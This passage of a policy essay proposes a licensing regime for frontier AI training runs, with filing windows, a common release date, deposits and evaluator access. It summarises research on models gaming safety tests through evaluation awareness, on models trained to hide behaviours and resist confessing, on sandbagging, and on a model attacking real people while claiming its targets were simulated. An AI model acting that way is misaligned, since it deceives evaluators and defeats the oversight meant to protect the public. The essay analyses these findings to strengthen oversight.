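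In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. A safety test can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better.

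Licence applicants need a published standard to prepare for a decision and challenge it, but publishing the standard may give models information about what a test measures. The regulator could publish it and keep the test scenarios secret.

The problem affects more than one company and country. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose within a few months from near zero to almost the American level. In 43% of audit transcripts for Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, reviewers found internal signs that awareness of a test had shaped a substantive choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, which a regulator would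 need to know.

The developer's training methods can make faults harder to find. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gave 56 language models hidden behaviours, trained them not to confess, and built an automated investigator to search for the behaviours. The investigator's success varied greatly with the training method. Models that had learned a behaviour from demonstrations were harder to audit than those that had learned it from artificial documents, and stronger training against confession made the audits harder still. A developer could therefore lower *q*, even by accident, by repeatedly training a model to do well on the regulator's tests.

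A regulator should also be slow to excuse a failure on the grounds that the model thought the test was unreal. During a UK AI Security Institute test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for believing that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that nothing is real.

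No single method of measuring alignment is good enough to be the sole basis for a licence decision. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits, and explains where each falls short. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties monitoring depends on are weakening, so monitoring may also be getting harder.

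Evaluators can learn more if they see how a developer made its model. The AI Futures Project thinks evaluators could probably detect sandbagging by training the model further on the tested tasks and checking the developer's research for signs that the developer taught the model to underperform. In the game, "hurried" describes what the firm did, so training records, test logs and dates may reveal haste that isn't visible in the finished model.

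Outside evaluators have begun to get some of this access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including Transluce, to assess its models from inside the company. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms for Transluce, whose staff get six weeks with several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

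Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of organisations but notes that they get less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged. OpenAI volunteered for these first pilots. A licence could make such access compulsory and require the findings to go to the regulator. If the developer can choose which records evaluators see, the evaluations give only weak evidence about *q*.

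### A standard that newcomers can meet

The combined design starts with a qualification licence for any training run above a computation threshold. The standard for qualifying would cover safety testing, protection against theft, access for evaluators, and what the developer will do if a test goes badly.

*Certified Safe* offers a suitable sequence. A developer first applies for authorisation to train, giving details of the model, a timetable and a forecast of the model's capabilities. During training, the regulator and developer agree on requirements for release and an experiment to check each one. The developer then runs the experiments, and the regulator decides whether the model may launch. Models used inside the company can also cause harm, so the combined design would require the same approval before internal use.

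Leading companies may influence the standard. Karpf observes that Anthropic, which wants to set the industry's pace, is currently winning the race. The regulator can limit this influence by requiring results instead of a particular company's methods. For example, it might require that a skilled attacker fail to steal the model in a trial, and let each applicant decide how to protect it. The regulator would still need officials who understand the technology well enough to judge an unfamiliar method.

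A standard may also make development safer without making it slower. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight. It does not limit the speed of development. Gan estimates that raising every developer's safety work from 5% to 25% of its computing power would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%, but that developers would also put more computing power into capabilities, which would offset part of the benefit. A safety standard therefore needs a second rule that makes speed less valuable.

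### Filing windows and a common release date

The authority could open a filing window every three months. At the recent growth rate, the typical frontier run gets about 50% larger in that time, so missing a window would hurt a developer, but much less than missing an annual one.

To stop developers from racing to launch instead, the authority would also set an earliest date on which models from each round could be sold or used for AI research. Suppose training runs may start on 1 April and the models may launch from 1 October. A developer that finishes in August gains nothing by hurrying. One that finds a fault in late September can fix it and launch in November, losing some sales but keeping its licence.

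Customers would sometimes have to wait for a model that was already safe and ready. The regulator can shorten the wait by setting the date close to when a careful run would normally finish, but it has to know roughly how long such a run takes. If it picks a date that only a hurried firm can meet, firms will race again. The companies should not choose the date among themselves, because competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law. Gan notes that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns.

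A more serious objection is that this design allows more risky runs than an exclusive licence does. In the game, three careful firms leave society with a net loss of 20 if each run carries a 2% risk. Three firms would break even at a risk of about 1.7% per run, and five at 1%. If careful work cannot bring the risk that low, the authority should limit the number of runs in each round and draw lots among qualified developers. A lottery for a single run produces the same expected gain of 60 as the auction and does not favour the richest firm. It should also attract fewer speculators than the American mobile licence lotteries did, because applicants must first pass a demanding standard. Firms that lose can enter the next draw, and they have no reason to hurry because winners are chosen at random.

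### Short terms and no credit for past computation

Each licence would cover one training run and expire after perhaps 18 months, with no presumption of renewal. This would prevent an early licence from becoming a permanent advantage and let the regulator raise the standard as models become more capable. The AI Futures Project argues that extra time is most valuable late in the development of highly automated AI research, when AI poses the greatest risks and can help the most. Short terms would let the regulator leave longer intervals between licensing rounds at that stage.

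Investors may hesitate to finance a data centre that will outlast the developer's licence, although its chips would keep some value because they can also serve customers or be rented to other companies. Frequent licence applications would also give officials more chances to favour friends or punish critics. Written reasons, appeals and a deadline for decisions would reduce that risk. The deadline should not be so short that unsafe models are approved because officials ran out of time. According to *Certified Safe*, a 1938 law gave American drug regulators 60 days to reject an unsafe drug, and Congress extended this to 180 days in 1962 after a drug caused birth defects.

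The authority would give no credit for past computation, because doing so would set off another race to build a record. An established company could reasonably reply that its experience makes it safer. The authority should consider relevant experience, such as how the company handled incidents and whether its earlier forecasts were accurate, but not the size of its past runs, because a large run does not show that the developer was careful. Newcomers could build a record with models below the threshold or hire people who have done the work elsewhere. They would still start with less evidence of safety, so the standard should let them make up for it with closer supervision.

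### Safety milestones and limits on resale

A developer would keep its licence by meeting safety milestones and would have no deadline for finishing the training run. It might have to pass a security inspection before starting, let evaluators examine the model at set points during training, and fix any serious faults before continuing. A developer that paused to investigate a problem would then still be complying with its licence.

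Some developers might hold licences without using them, but this matters little when every qualified applicant can get one. If the authority limits the number of runs, it should require evidence that the developer has the staff and computing power to start, and offer any unused place to the next firm in the draw.

Developers might also treat the milestones as paperwork, much as miners did the cheapest work that would keep a claim. A deposit that a developer loses for hiding a fault or skipping a required test would discourage this. Suppose the common release date works badly, and a hurried firm that escapes detection still takes 80% of the market. It can then expect 68 against a careful rival. If evaluators catch it, it loses its place in the market and a deposit of *D*, and bears the rival's 2% risk. Care is better if

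68(1 − *q*) − (2 + *D*)*q* < 46, or *q* > 22/(70 + *D*).

With no deposit, evaluators must catch at least 31% of hurried runs to make care the better choice, even against a hurried rival. A deposit of 10 lowers this threshold to 28%, and a deposit of 50 lowers it to 18%. All three are well below the 46% required in a winner-takes-all race, so moderately good tests may be enough when the licence rules also reduce the reward for speed.

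The larger deposit equals half the prize, and few newcomers could raise that much. A small deposit combined with better access for evaluators would harm competition less. Penalties may also deter less than the formula implies. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants often chose the unsafe option even in the version of the game with the highest private risk.

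Finally, developers could not sell their licences, because a buyer's safeguards may be worse. This would make it harder for a startup to recover its money if it gave up. It could still sell its chips, data or entire business, and the buyer could apply in the next window. A takeover would require a new review, because otherwise a large company could collect licences by buying small ones. When runs are scarce, reviewers should also check whether the buyer already controls another licensed developer.

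### When another design would be better

If careful training is much more dangerous than the game assumes, limiting the number of runs matters more than keeping entry open. Two runs have an expected loss for society when each carries a risk above 2.5%. Between 2.5% and 5%, only a single run is worthwhile, so a lottery for one licence or a joint project would be better. Above 5%, even one careful run has an expected loss, and the government should not license any. A pause is also risky if chips pile up in the meantime, because development could be very fast when it ends.

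If tests prove reliable, however, a qualification licence alone might be enough. The regulator could then drop the common release date and let safe models reach customers sooner. Models too small to cause serious harm need no licence.

A cap or a common limit on computing power would be better if the main danger is the speed of the whole industry, even when each developer is careful. In Gan's model, when one developer cuts its capability research to the level best for the group, its two rivals respond by cutting theirs only from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that the same limit would achieve if it applied to everyone. A numerical limit also leaves officials less discretion to abuse, but it works only if computing power remains a useful measure of danger.

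In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that two evenly matched firms may both pause while they are only slightly ahead of what safety research can handle, but race once they are far ahead. A licensing system may therefore be easier to enforce if it starts before developers get that far ahead.

None of these national designs can control a foreign developer. The AI Futures Project estimates that American companies lead Chinese ones by about four to eight months, and that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. A national regulator could set aside that time for safety work, but would risk losing the lead if it delayed companies for much longer. Amodei opposes a pause partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first.

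An agreement between countries would give the system more time, but only if each could monitor the other. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh show that when firms would stop only if their rivals did, but cannot monitor them perfectly, the contest becomes a war of attrition in which each holds out hoping the other will stop first. Two governments with similar aims could end up in the same contest, so they would need to agree on inspections before common filing windows.
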